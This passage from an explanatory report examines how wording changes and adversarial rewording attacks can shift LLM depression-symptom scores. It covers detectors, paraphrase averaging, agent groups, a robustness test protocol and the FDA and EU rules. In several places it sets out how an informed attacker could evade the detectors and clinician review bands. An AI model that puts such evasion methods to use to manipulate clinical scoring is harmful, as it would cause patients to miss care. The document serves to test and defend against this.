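A 10% false-alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare. If 10 messages in 1,000 are attacks, the detector catches nearly all 10 but also flags 99 of the other 990, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. False alarms may also be more common in some languages than others. ELECTRA would probably mark the Nigerian Pidgin phrase "My head dey heavy" as suspicious, and masking it would remove the symptom. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector needs a version of ELECTRA trained for the language of the text. Nobody has tested the detector on symptom scores, where the threshold would have to be in score points and well above the noise floor.

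The attacks in the test were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could add ELECTRA's score to the search filters, or have a language model rewrite the whole sentence so that no single word stands out. The detector also does not help people who naturally phrase things differently, because their text contains no replaced words to detect.

Rewriting every message into a standard form before scoring could help those people too. The simplest version replaces rare words with common synonyms. Zhu and colleagues tested FGWS, an existing detector that makes these replacements and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 62% to 91% of the altered texts. It did worst against attacks that don't rely on rare words.

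A language model could go further and reword the text before it is scored, turning "I've got to know the small hours very well lately" into "I have been awake at night recently". But if the model misses the idiom, the idiom never reaches the scorer. The model may also change the meaning, as Apple's rewriting tool did. The scorer should therefore receive both the original and the rewrite. An attacker would still treat the rewriting model and the scorer as one system and search for wording that gets past both.

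### Averaging over paraphrases

A scorer can also read several paraphrases of a message and average the scores. Suppose a model writes k paraphrases that all keep the meaning. Using the earlier breakdown of a score, the score of paraphrase i is

Sᵢ = t + b + wᵢ

where t is the true severity, b is the error that all the paraphrases share, and wᵢ is the error due to the wording of paraphrase i. Random variation between runs can be counted as part of wᵢ. If each wᵢ has an average of zero and a variance of v, and the errors are independent, the variance of their average is

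Var[(w₁ + … + wₖ) / k] = (1/k²) × kv = v/k

The error b appears in every score, so it also appears in full in the average. The expected squared error of the averaged score is therefore

b² + v/k

Suppose wording errors have a standard deviation of two points on the PHQ-9, so their variance v is 4, and the scorer is also three points too low for every version of this message. With one version, the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(9 + 4) = 3.6 points. Averaging the scores of eight paraphrases reduces it to √(9 + 0.5) = 3.1 points, and adding more paraphrases cannot bring it below 3.

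Paraphrases by the same model are unlikely to have independent errors. If each error has variance v and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of k errors has variance v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, which never falls below ρv. The table shows the standard deviation of this average when v = 4.

| Paraphrases | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
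| 8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Lin's study of depression ratings shows how much shared errors can matter, although it varied the models and instructions and left the participants' words alone. Lin measured dependability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between people. It was 0.11 for a single combination of model, instruction and answer format. Averaging over 11 models, five instructions and three formats, 165 combinations in all, raised it to 0.53. If all their errors had been independent, it would have reached

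0.11 / (0.11 + 0.89/165) = 0.95

The combinations fell short because they overlap. Each model appears in 15 of them and brings the same tendencies to all 15.

Averaging scores over several paraphrases should work best against an attack that depends on one exact word, since most paraphrases will drop that word. It can't help when the paraphrasing model carries over a change in meaning made by the attack. If someone replaces "drained" with "a bit tired", every paraphrase will describe mild tiredness. An informed attacker can also search for messages whose average score is low, though with k paraphrases each attempt takes k times as much computation. With eight paraphrases, the clinic has to generate eight extra texts and run at least eight scorings per message.

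### Quoted evidence and separate item scores

Some scorers must cite the words behind each score. Kebe and colleagues' prompt for psychiatric interviews covers one symptom at a time and requires a short explanation and the line numbers of two or three key statements. A program can easily check that a cited line exists, which matters because some models cite phrases that nobody said. A clinician can then read the lines instead of trusting the score.

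*EDA* (Fu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) labels the evidence in more detail. Its system searches a transcript for passages about each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, including passages that count against a symptom. It records whether each passage describes the speaker's current experience, a past one, a denial or somebody else's experience. These labels would help with changes of time and negation. The system was tested on detecting depression in two collections of videos, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 7.6 points higher than the same model's without the system in one collection and 9.9 points higher in the other. The system also analysed voices and faces, so the gain can't be credited to the passages. It gives a yes-or-no answer, not symptom scores.

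Requiring quotations protects better against a raised score than a lowered one. To raise a score, an attacker has to produce a sentence that a reviewer can inspect. When a scorer misses an indirect phrase, it has nothing to quote. A strict requirement for explicit evidence, like the instruction Lin tested, could make such misses more common.

Scoring each symptom separately limits how much rewording a single phrase can change the total score. If the sleep item depends only on what the person said about sleep, rewording that statement can change the total by at most three points. ADAPTS takes this furthest, with one agent per symptom. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) divides the PHQ-8 items among specialist agents for four groups of symptoms, then adds the scores by a fixed rule and applies the cut-off of 10.

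Evidence is mixed on whether separate scores are more accurate. Kebe and colleagues found smaller errors with separate scores. Lin found that the two methods ranked people equally well, but that in 8 of 11 models, adding up item scores gave higher totals than asking for the total directly. Neither study tested whether separate scores depend less on wording. The protection fails if every agent reads the whole conversation and forms the same general impression. An attacker who knows the design would reword one sentence for each symptom.

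### Agents that check each other

A system can also have several models discuss a case before it answers. In *Small Agent Group is the Future of Digital Health*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared a group of ten small agents with a single model of about 70 billion parameters. Three agents reason about the case, three look up medical references, two check for safety, and two weigh the arguments and decide. The table gives accuracy on two sets of medical questions for the versions built on Llama.

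| System | MedQA | NEJM-MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| one 70-billion-parameter model | 59.8% | 42.4% |
| ten 3-billion-parameter agents | 84.6% | 64.9% |
| the group without looking up references | 78.9% | 54.0% |
| agents that vote without discussion | 74.8% | 52.1% |

Meng and colleagues report that the group also kept nearly all its accuracy when they added linguistic noise to the questions, while the single models got steadily worse. The group's results varied less between runs. On NEJM-MedQA, the standard deviation of its accuracy over five runs was 1.5 points, compared with 4.2 for the single model.

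The comparison with the single model may overstate the group's advantage. The large model got 60% of the MedQA questions right, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 66% in the earlier experiment on reworded medical questions. The two studies used different selections of questions, but this still suggests a weak baseline. Part of the group's advantage also came from looking things up, but reference books don't contain information about how tired a particular patient feels.

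Discussion between agents can spread errors as well as correct them. Meng and colleagues describe cases of "hallucinated consensus" in ordinary debates, where one agent invents a guideline and the others accept it. In a symptom scorer, ten agents built on the same model may all miss the same idiom, which is the shared error b from the averaging example. Mixing Llama and Qwen agents slightly raised accuracy on NEJM-MedQA, to 70.5%, compared with 64.9% and 68.1% for the unmixed groups.

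A second opinion doesn't guarantee a better score either. In one example from Tang's dissertation, a model had given a PHQ-8 total of 10. When it was told that another evaluator had given 5, it reread the case, gave reasons for the 10 and kept it. Fu and colleagues tried a version of their system in which one agent challenged each piece of audio or video evidence and another settled the dispute, but in the final design they replaced both agents with a single check against the recording.

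The ten agents took about a minute per question, roughly twice as long as the large model. This would be tolerable for a finished transcript but awkward in a live chat. An attacker who knew about the group would run the same search against all of it, which would take more computation. Wording that works against one model tends to work less well against others, as Kaneko found with paper reviews, so a group of different models should be the hardest to fool.

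The order of checks also affects which cases are missed. *Beyond Simulations* describes Ash, a mental-health chatbot with a separate system for detecting suicide risk. A fast filter flags possible cases, and a slower language model then verifies them. Because the language model checks only flagged cases, it cannot catch an indirect hint that the weaker filter misses. The filter is therefore set to miss as little as possible.

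### Follow-up questions and missing scores

The simplest way to resolve an ambiguous phrase is to ask a follow-up question. If a person says "I've got to know the small hours very well lately", a system could ask on how many of the past 14 days they had trouble sleeping. The answer would be close to a questionnaire response, with little room for different wording. Models found about twice as many of the reported symptoms in the diagnostic interviews as in the life-history interviews. In a study with simulated patients, vague answers did not measurably worsen the performance of models that could ask more questions, but the study had no comparison group of models that couldn't ask them.

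A direct question also means that someone who wants a low score can no longer rely on mild but truthful words and has to give a false answer. It won't stop a person who is willing to lie, or one who says "no" out of embarrassment. Direct questions also lengthen the interview, and asking a long series of them amounts to reading the questionnaire aloud.

SINAI's system already asks about unclear symptoms, but gives them a 0 if they stay unclear. Returning "not enough evidence" instead keeps the uncertainty visible. If the scored items add up to L and m items have no score, the total must lie between

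L and L + 3m

Suppose a PHQ-9 scorer adds up seven items to 8 and can't score the other two. The total is between 8 and 14, a range that includes the cut-off of 10, so the system should ask about the two missing symptoms or refer the case to a clinician. If the seven items add up to 3, the total can't exceed 9, so the missing items can't bring it to the cut-off. Under this rule, an attacker gains nothing by describing a symptom in words the scorer doesn't recognise. The rule doesn't protect against wording that the scorer recognises but rates as too mild.

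The range becomes too wide if many items are missing. On average, the EviDial transcripts had no evidence for about 3.4 of the eight items per person, which leaves a range of some 10 points. Withholding scores is therefore practical only if someone then asks the missing questions.

A scorer can also withhold its result when several models disagree. Lin tried this after using 40 participants' questionnaires to reset the models' cut-offs. The majority decision was right for 78% of the remaining participants, and for 86% of those on whom at least 80% of the models agreed. But the rule set aside 21 of the 45 people who had reached the PHQ-8 cut-off and only 22 of the 104 who had not. Much of the improvement came from leaving out difficult cases, and these were disproportionately the people screening is meant to find. The higher accuracy doesn't help them unless someone reviews their cases promptly.

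### Questionnaires and clinicians

A clinic can also have everyone fill in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. The wording of a person's messages can't affect the PHQ-9 total, so a large gap between that total and the model's score is a reason to review the case. This check is probably the strongest protection for people whose natural way of speaking misleads the model. It does little against someone who deliberately understates symptoms in both the messages and the questionnaire.

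It would also produce many cases to review. When Lin had reasonably accurate scorers flag the same share of people as the questionnaire did, the two still gave different results for 24% of participants. A clinic might then ask what the scorer adds, since in Lin's data, 40 questionnaires alone gave nearly as precise an estimate of how common depression was as the same questionnaires combined with the models' ratings. A conversation may still reveal things that a questionnaire doesn't cover, but finding those is a different purpose from reproducing the questionnaire's total.

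Researchers can also use the questionnaires to correct the scorer's general bias, though a correction may not carry over to a new setting. Lin subtracted the average overrating in one set of interviews from the scores in a second set, recorded in the same laboratory with a different interviewing system. The typical share of people flagged in the second set fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% had reached the cut-off on their own questionnaires. It worked better to choose a cut-off that flagged the right share of people in the first set and apply it to the second, where it flagged 37%.

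The last safeguard is for a clinician to read the messages of people who score just below the cut-off. In the earlier example of a clinic that screens 1,000 people, 220 are already due for an assessment with a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10. Reviewing everyone who scores 8 or 9 would add an estimated 106 people, 7 of them depressed, and would catch anyone whom rewording had pushed down into that range from 10 or 11. Extending the review to scores of 7 would add another 57 people, 3 of them depressed.

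The clinician has to read the original messages before seeing the score, since a low number may make a worrying phrase seem less serious. An attacker who knows about the review would try to score well below the scores it covers. On the PHQ-9, lowering three items from 3 to 0 takes nine points off the total, enough to move someone from 15 to 6. A clinic could also review a random sample of low scores, which an attacker can't avoid by aiming for a particular low total.

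## How to test whether a scorer is robust to wording

A clinic or developer can test whether a scorer is robust to wording by combining methods that researchers have already used, mostly on other tasks. Nobody seems to have run the whole test on a symptom scorer. It requires real conversations, clinicians' time, and a scorer with the same model version, instructions and settings that will be used with patients.

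### The test, step by step

1. Choose conversations from people in every severity band, with extra ones from people near the cut-off. Each person also needs an independent reference, such as the diagnostic interviews in the studies that Negeri and colleagues pooled.
2. Score every original conversation about ten times to measure the noise floor, building on the repeated runs that Loweimi and colleagues and Xu and Hu used.
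3. Write several rewordings of each conversation, some with single synonyms and some with whole messages paraphrased. A model can draft them, as in Alkaeed and colleagues' medical experiment, but people should add the idioms and indirect phrases that a model might avoid. The interviewer's questions stay the same.
4. Have at least two clinicians score all the versions on the instrument, in random order and blind to the model's scores and to which version is the original. Some originals should come up twice. Keep a pair only if both versions get the same item scores, allowing for the clinicians' own variation.
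5. Run the scorer on each accepted rewording as many times as on the original, and calculate the score shifts.
6. Report the results by item, severity band and patient group, with the number of people behind each figure.

Step 4 takes the most work. Sixty conversations with five rewordings each make 360 versions, counting the originals. Running the scorer ten times on each version gives 3,600 scorings, which a computer can do overnight. If two clinicians each read every version once, that is 720 readings, or 60 hours in total at five minutes per reading. A clinic with less time could reword only the passages about two or three symptoms and have the clinicians score just those.

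The clinicians will reject some pairs, and the clinic should publish how many and what kind. If most of the rejected pairs contain idioms, the remaining pairs will contain fewer idioms than real speech does, and the scorer will look more robust than it is.

Adding people near the cut-off makes the test more informative but inflates the overall rate of band changes. Suppose half the people in the test are near the cut-off and 30% of them change band, while only 2% of the others do. The overall rate in the test would be 16%. In a clinic where only 15% of people are near the cut-off, it would be 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 2%, or about 6%.

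Measuring robustness within a patient group takes more people than it may seem to. If rewording changes the score band for three people in a group of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Ten rewordings for each of 30 people provide less information than one rewording for each of 300 people, because one person's rewordings share the same symptoms and much of the same language.

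Rewordings that people write without seeing any scores show the effect of natural rewording. Measuring the effect of an attack requires a search like Kaneko's, followed by the same blind check and fresh runs. The two sets of results should be kept separate. A scorer that also conducts the interview also needs to be tested in live conversations.

### Measures for scores on a short scale

For each pair, let d be the average score of the rewording minus the average score of the original.

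| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Mean signed shift | the average of all the values of d |
| Mean absolute shift | the average size of d, ignoring plus and minus signs |
| Worst shift per person | among one person's rewordings, the d furthest from zero |
| Band-flip rate | the share of pairs whose two totals fall in different bands or on opposite sides of the cut-off |
| Sensitivity, before and after | depressed people at or above the cut-off, divided by all depressed people |
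| Specificity, before and after | people without depression below the cut-off, divided by all people without depression |

The mean signed shift shows whether rewording makes people look better or worse on average. The worst shift plays the same role as worst-case instability in the medical experiment. It grows with the number of rewordings, so two scorers can be compared on this measure only if each person has the same number of rewordings.

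Random variation alone can push several of these measures above zero. If repeated scores of the same text have a standard deviation of one point, two runs differ by 1.1 points on average. The clinic should calculate each measure twice, once between originals and rewordings and once between repeated runs on the originals, using the same number of runs each time.

A test should count band flips in single runs if the clinic will act on a single run. Averaging ten runs gives a better estimate of the effect of wording, but it hides flips that patients would experience.

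Item scores need one more table because they are ordinal, which means the numbers give an order but not equal distances. On the PHQ-9, going from "not at all" to "several days" isn't necessarily the same amount of change as going from "more than half the days" to "nearly every day", but an average treats both as one point. A four-by-four table instead counts how often each original score became each new one. It would also show whether drops to 0 are especially common, as they could be under a rule like SINAI's.

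### How a mean shift of zero can hide two band flips

The five people below are invented. Their scorer estimates PHQ-9 totals, and the cut-off is 10.

| Person | Depressed, by interview | Original total | Reworded total | Shift | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | 3 | 4 | +1 | minimal, unchanged |
| Ben | no | 8 | 11 | +3 | mild → moderate |
| Carla | yes | 11 | 8 | −3 | moderate → mild |
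| Dev | yes | 17 | 16 | −1 | moderately severe, unchanged |
| Ewa | yes | 22 | 22 | 0 | severe, unchanged |

The shifts cancel out, so the mean signed shift is zero. The scorer flags three people before the rewording and three after it, so a clinic that tracked only its average score and number of referrals would not notice the shifts.

But Ben now gets an assessment he doesn't need, and Carla misses one she needs. The band-flip rate is 2/5 = 40%, and the mean absolute shift is 8/5 = 1.6 points. Sensitivity falls from 100% to 67% because the scorer now finds only two of the three depressed people. Specificity falls from 100% to 50%.

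Testing one rewording per person can also miss a problem. Suppose two more rewordings of Carla's messages both score 11. Her average shift over the three rewordings is then only −1, but her worst shift is still −3, and someone who used the first wording would still go unnoticed.

### Edits that should change the score

A scorer that ignores the message and gives everyone a total of 10 would show no score shifts or severity-band flips when messages are reworded. A test therefore also needs edits that change how severe a symptom is, to check that the score changes to match.

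This distinction comes from CheckList, a method for testing language software. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the method from software engineering in their paper *Beyond Accuracy*. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. CheckList also includes minimum functionality tests, which are simple examples with known answers. For instance, a person who reports sleeping well every night for two weeks should score 0 for sleep.

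A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and its successor RoBERTa on tweets to airlines. Swapping neutral words changed the predicted sentiment in 10.2% of tests for both models. A second test added an insult such as "You are lame", which should not make a tweet seem more positive. Allowing for a small margin, BERT passed all of these tests, while RoBERTa failed 13.2%.

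Another of the study's tasks, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, is closer to symptom scoring. BERT and RoBERTa were both about 91% accurate on the standard test data, and replacing a word with a synonym changed their answers in about 13% of cases. But BERT failed 62% of the tests on the difference between "is" and "used to be", and RoBERTa failed 97%. A scorer with that weakness would count last year's insomnia as current. Models have improved a great deal since 2020, so these rates are weak evidence about current scorers, but they show that a model can have high accuracy and still have a basic fault.

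For the PHQ-9, pairs of both kinds could look like this:

| Symptom | Original | New version | Correct item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| low mood | I've felt down nearly every day | I've felt low nearly every day | 3 → 3 |
| sleep | I've slept badly nearly every night | I've slept badly on a few nights | 3 → 1 |
| concentration | I haven't been able to concentrate most days | I've been able to concentrate every day | 2 → 0 |
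| energy | I've been worn out nearly every day | I was worn out nearly every day last spring | 3 → 0 or no score |
| appetite | I've had no appetite most days | My sister has had no appetite most days | 2 → 0 or no score |

CheckList's templates can produce many such pairs at once. The PHQ-9 asks how often a person has felt "down, depressed, or hopeless". Combining those three words with the four possible frequencies gives 12 short messages. A scorer that follows the questionnaire should give the same item score whichever word appears, and the score should rise from 0 to 3 with the frequency. To find more words, Ribeiro and colleagues combined a language model's suggestions with WordNet's synonyms to keep only synonyms that suit the sentence. This would reduce the wrong-sense problem that Chiang and Lee found in PWWS. But template sentences are much tidier than real speech, so they can supplement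 the reworded conversations but not replace them.

The two kinds of test work best when run on the same messages. A scorer passes on a message if its score for the rewording stays within the noise floor and its score for the edited version moves in the right direction by more than the noise floor. The scorer that always gives 10 then passes on no messages. An erratic scorer also does badly, because its high noise floor makes the first condition easy to meet but real changes in severity hard to detect.

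According to *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), CheckList's paired tests check the relation between two outputs, not whether either is correct, so a clinic can use conversations for which it has no diagnosis. However, a scorer with a constant bias could pass both kinds of paired test, so the clinic still needs the sensitivity and specificity figures.

### How the test relates to reliability

Psychologists have long measured the consistency of questionnaires in two ways that resemble parts of this test. For test-retest reliability, the same people fill in the same questionnaire twice, often a week or two apart, and the researcher correlates their total scores. For parallel-forms reliability, people fill in two versions of a questionnaire that have different questions but should measure the same thing equally well.

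Scoring the same text repeatedly is a much less demanding test than a test-retest study, because the person's mood, memory and choice of words can't vary when the text is fixed. A scorer can be consistent on a saved transcript and still give different totals when it interviews the same person on Monday and again on Thursday. To measure that variation, a clinic would have to repeat the interview, preferably with a questionnaire each time to check whether the symptoms had changed.

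An original message and an accepted rewording are closer to parallel forms of a test, except that the answers differ between versions rather than the questions. Strictly parallel forms must have the same average and the same spread, so a high correlation between them isn't enough. If rewording lowered every total by three points, the correlation would still be 1, but the number of missed cases would more than double by Negeri and colleagues' figures.

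The two kinds of reliability study together allow an estimate of how much the wording itself contributes. Using the earlier breakdown of a score, suppose that wording effects have a variance of σ²w and random variation between runs has a variance of σ²e. Then

variance of the difference between two runs on the same text = 2σ²e

variance of the difference between an original and a rewording = 2σ²w + 2σ²e

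Subtracting the first variance from the second and halving the result gives σ²w. If the two variances are 2 and 6, σ²w is 2, and the wording adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The calculation assumes that each score comes from a single run and that the wording effects in the two versions are unrelated. If a rewording keeps most of the original words, the effects will be similar and the estimate will be too low. *JudgeSense* describes a problem with subtracting a noise floor, so a clinic should publish both variances, not just the difference.

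### Attacks built from the language of people with depression

The results also depend on what kind of rewording the test uses. Ferrario, Sedlakova and Trachsel (2024), in *The Role of Humanization and Robustness of Large Language Models*, argue that the usual perturbations (adding typing errors, swapping synonyms, or translating a text into another language and back) are too general for mental health. They want "contextualised" attacks modelled on how people with depression speak and write. They are mainly concerned with chatbots that offer therapeutic support, but one of their examples is a model that labels a patient's sentence as normal or alerting, which is close to symptom scoring.

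Earlier research found that, on average, people with depression pause more and for longer, use more first-person pronouns and modifying adverbs, build simpler sentences, and return repeatedly to the same thoughts. These patterns can change as the illness gets better or worse.

A generic attack on the message "I feel drained most afternoons" might misspell "drained" or replace it with "sapped". A contextualised attack might produce "I just feel really drained, I do, most afternoons I'm just drained." The contextualised version sounds like something a patient could say, so a failure on it matters more to a clinic than a failure on a random typing error. But it also changes several features of the message at once, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

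Such an attack can easily change the severity a text conveys, as well as its style. Adding "really" could justify a higher score under the SINAI anchors, though not on the PHQ-9. Repetition can be a sign of rumination, and one PHQ-9 item covers speaking noticeably slowly, so pauses can also be evidence of a symptom. The clinicians' blind check is therefore at least as necessary here as it is for synonyms.

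Ferrario and colleagues want a model to ignore irrelevant variation and also recognise the language patterns of depression, but these aims can conflict in a symptom scorer. A scorer that treats "I" and "me" as signs of depression might give higher scores to people who simply talk about themselves a lot, and Rai and colleagues found the link between these words and depression only among White users. Testing the same pattern in several patient groups would show whether the scorer has learned this shortcut.

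The proposal remains untested. Ferrario and colleagues ran no experiment, and they used ChatGPT-4 to write their sample utterances for mild and severe depression. They knew of no public collection of conversations between patients with depression and their therapists. To get suitable data, they suggest recording patients' conversations with a system in controlled settings and having therapists and patients review the recordings.

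A clinic could start smaller by asking patients to say the same thing in another way. The patients could also confirm, better than any outside reader, that both versions describe what they felt. Generic perturbations would still be worth including because they take almost no effort and make it possible to compare scorers from different developers.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. According to FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), mental-health "diagnostics" include products that help assess or monitor a patient. A symptom scorer sold for screening patients would probably qualify. A general wellness app that makes no claims about illness may fall outside FDA's review.

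FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. FDA asked it about a hypothetical chatbot that treats major depression, including a version that would also diagnose people without a clinician. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members advised developers to account for false negatives, recruit study participants who resemble real patients, and keep monitoring a device after its release. Members also listed model bias and changes in performance over time among the risks. The summary contains no recommendation to test reworded messages.

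FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that two speakers from MIT at the same meeting urged FDA to require an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test a product. Outsiders could use it to run the test described here, but attackers could also use it to search for a successful rewording, so the developer would need to control who has access.

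FDA came closer to asking for a rewording test on 18 August 2026, when it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The consultancy Innolitics summarises the paper's ten proposed areas of testing in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). One area covers repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of inputs and long conversations. Another compares patient groups, including people with different dialects and levels of literacy. The repeated runs, paraphrases and group comparisons correspond to the noise floor, rewordings and group results in the test above.

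Innolitics also reports that FDA wants developers to test the finished product and not just the underlying model, set the methods and pass marks in advance, and use judges independent of the developer. A language model could be one of those judges, but this is risky for rewording tests because it might misread the same idiom as the scorer. Developers might also have to repeat the tests after changing a device, which would matter for a scorer whose underlying model comes from another company and can change without warning.

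None of this is binding, since FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that FDA received hundreds of comments. A separate draft guidance on AI devices mentions repeatability studies, reproducibility studies and subgroup comparisons, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. No developer has yet had to meet such expectations for a generative AI product in mental health, because there were none among the 1,614 AI devices on FDA's list as of 29 September 2026, according to Moen (2026) in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*.

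Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is a binding rule that does not apply yet. It requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them, which could reasonably cover natural rewording. Where appropriate, developers must also protect these systems against inputs designed to make them fail, which would include rewording attacks. The article sets no limit on score shifts or band flips, so a developer would still have to choose and defend one.

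Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. A symptom scorer sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date, while one that sorts emergency patients by urgency could fall under the earlier date.
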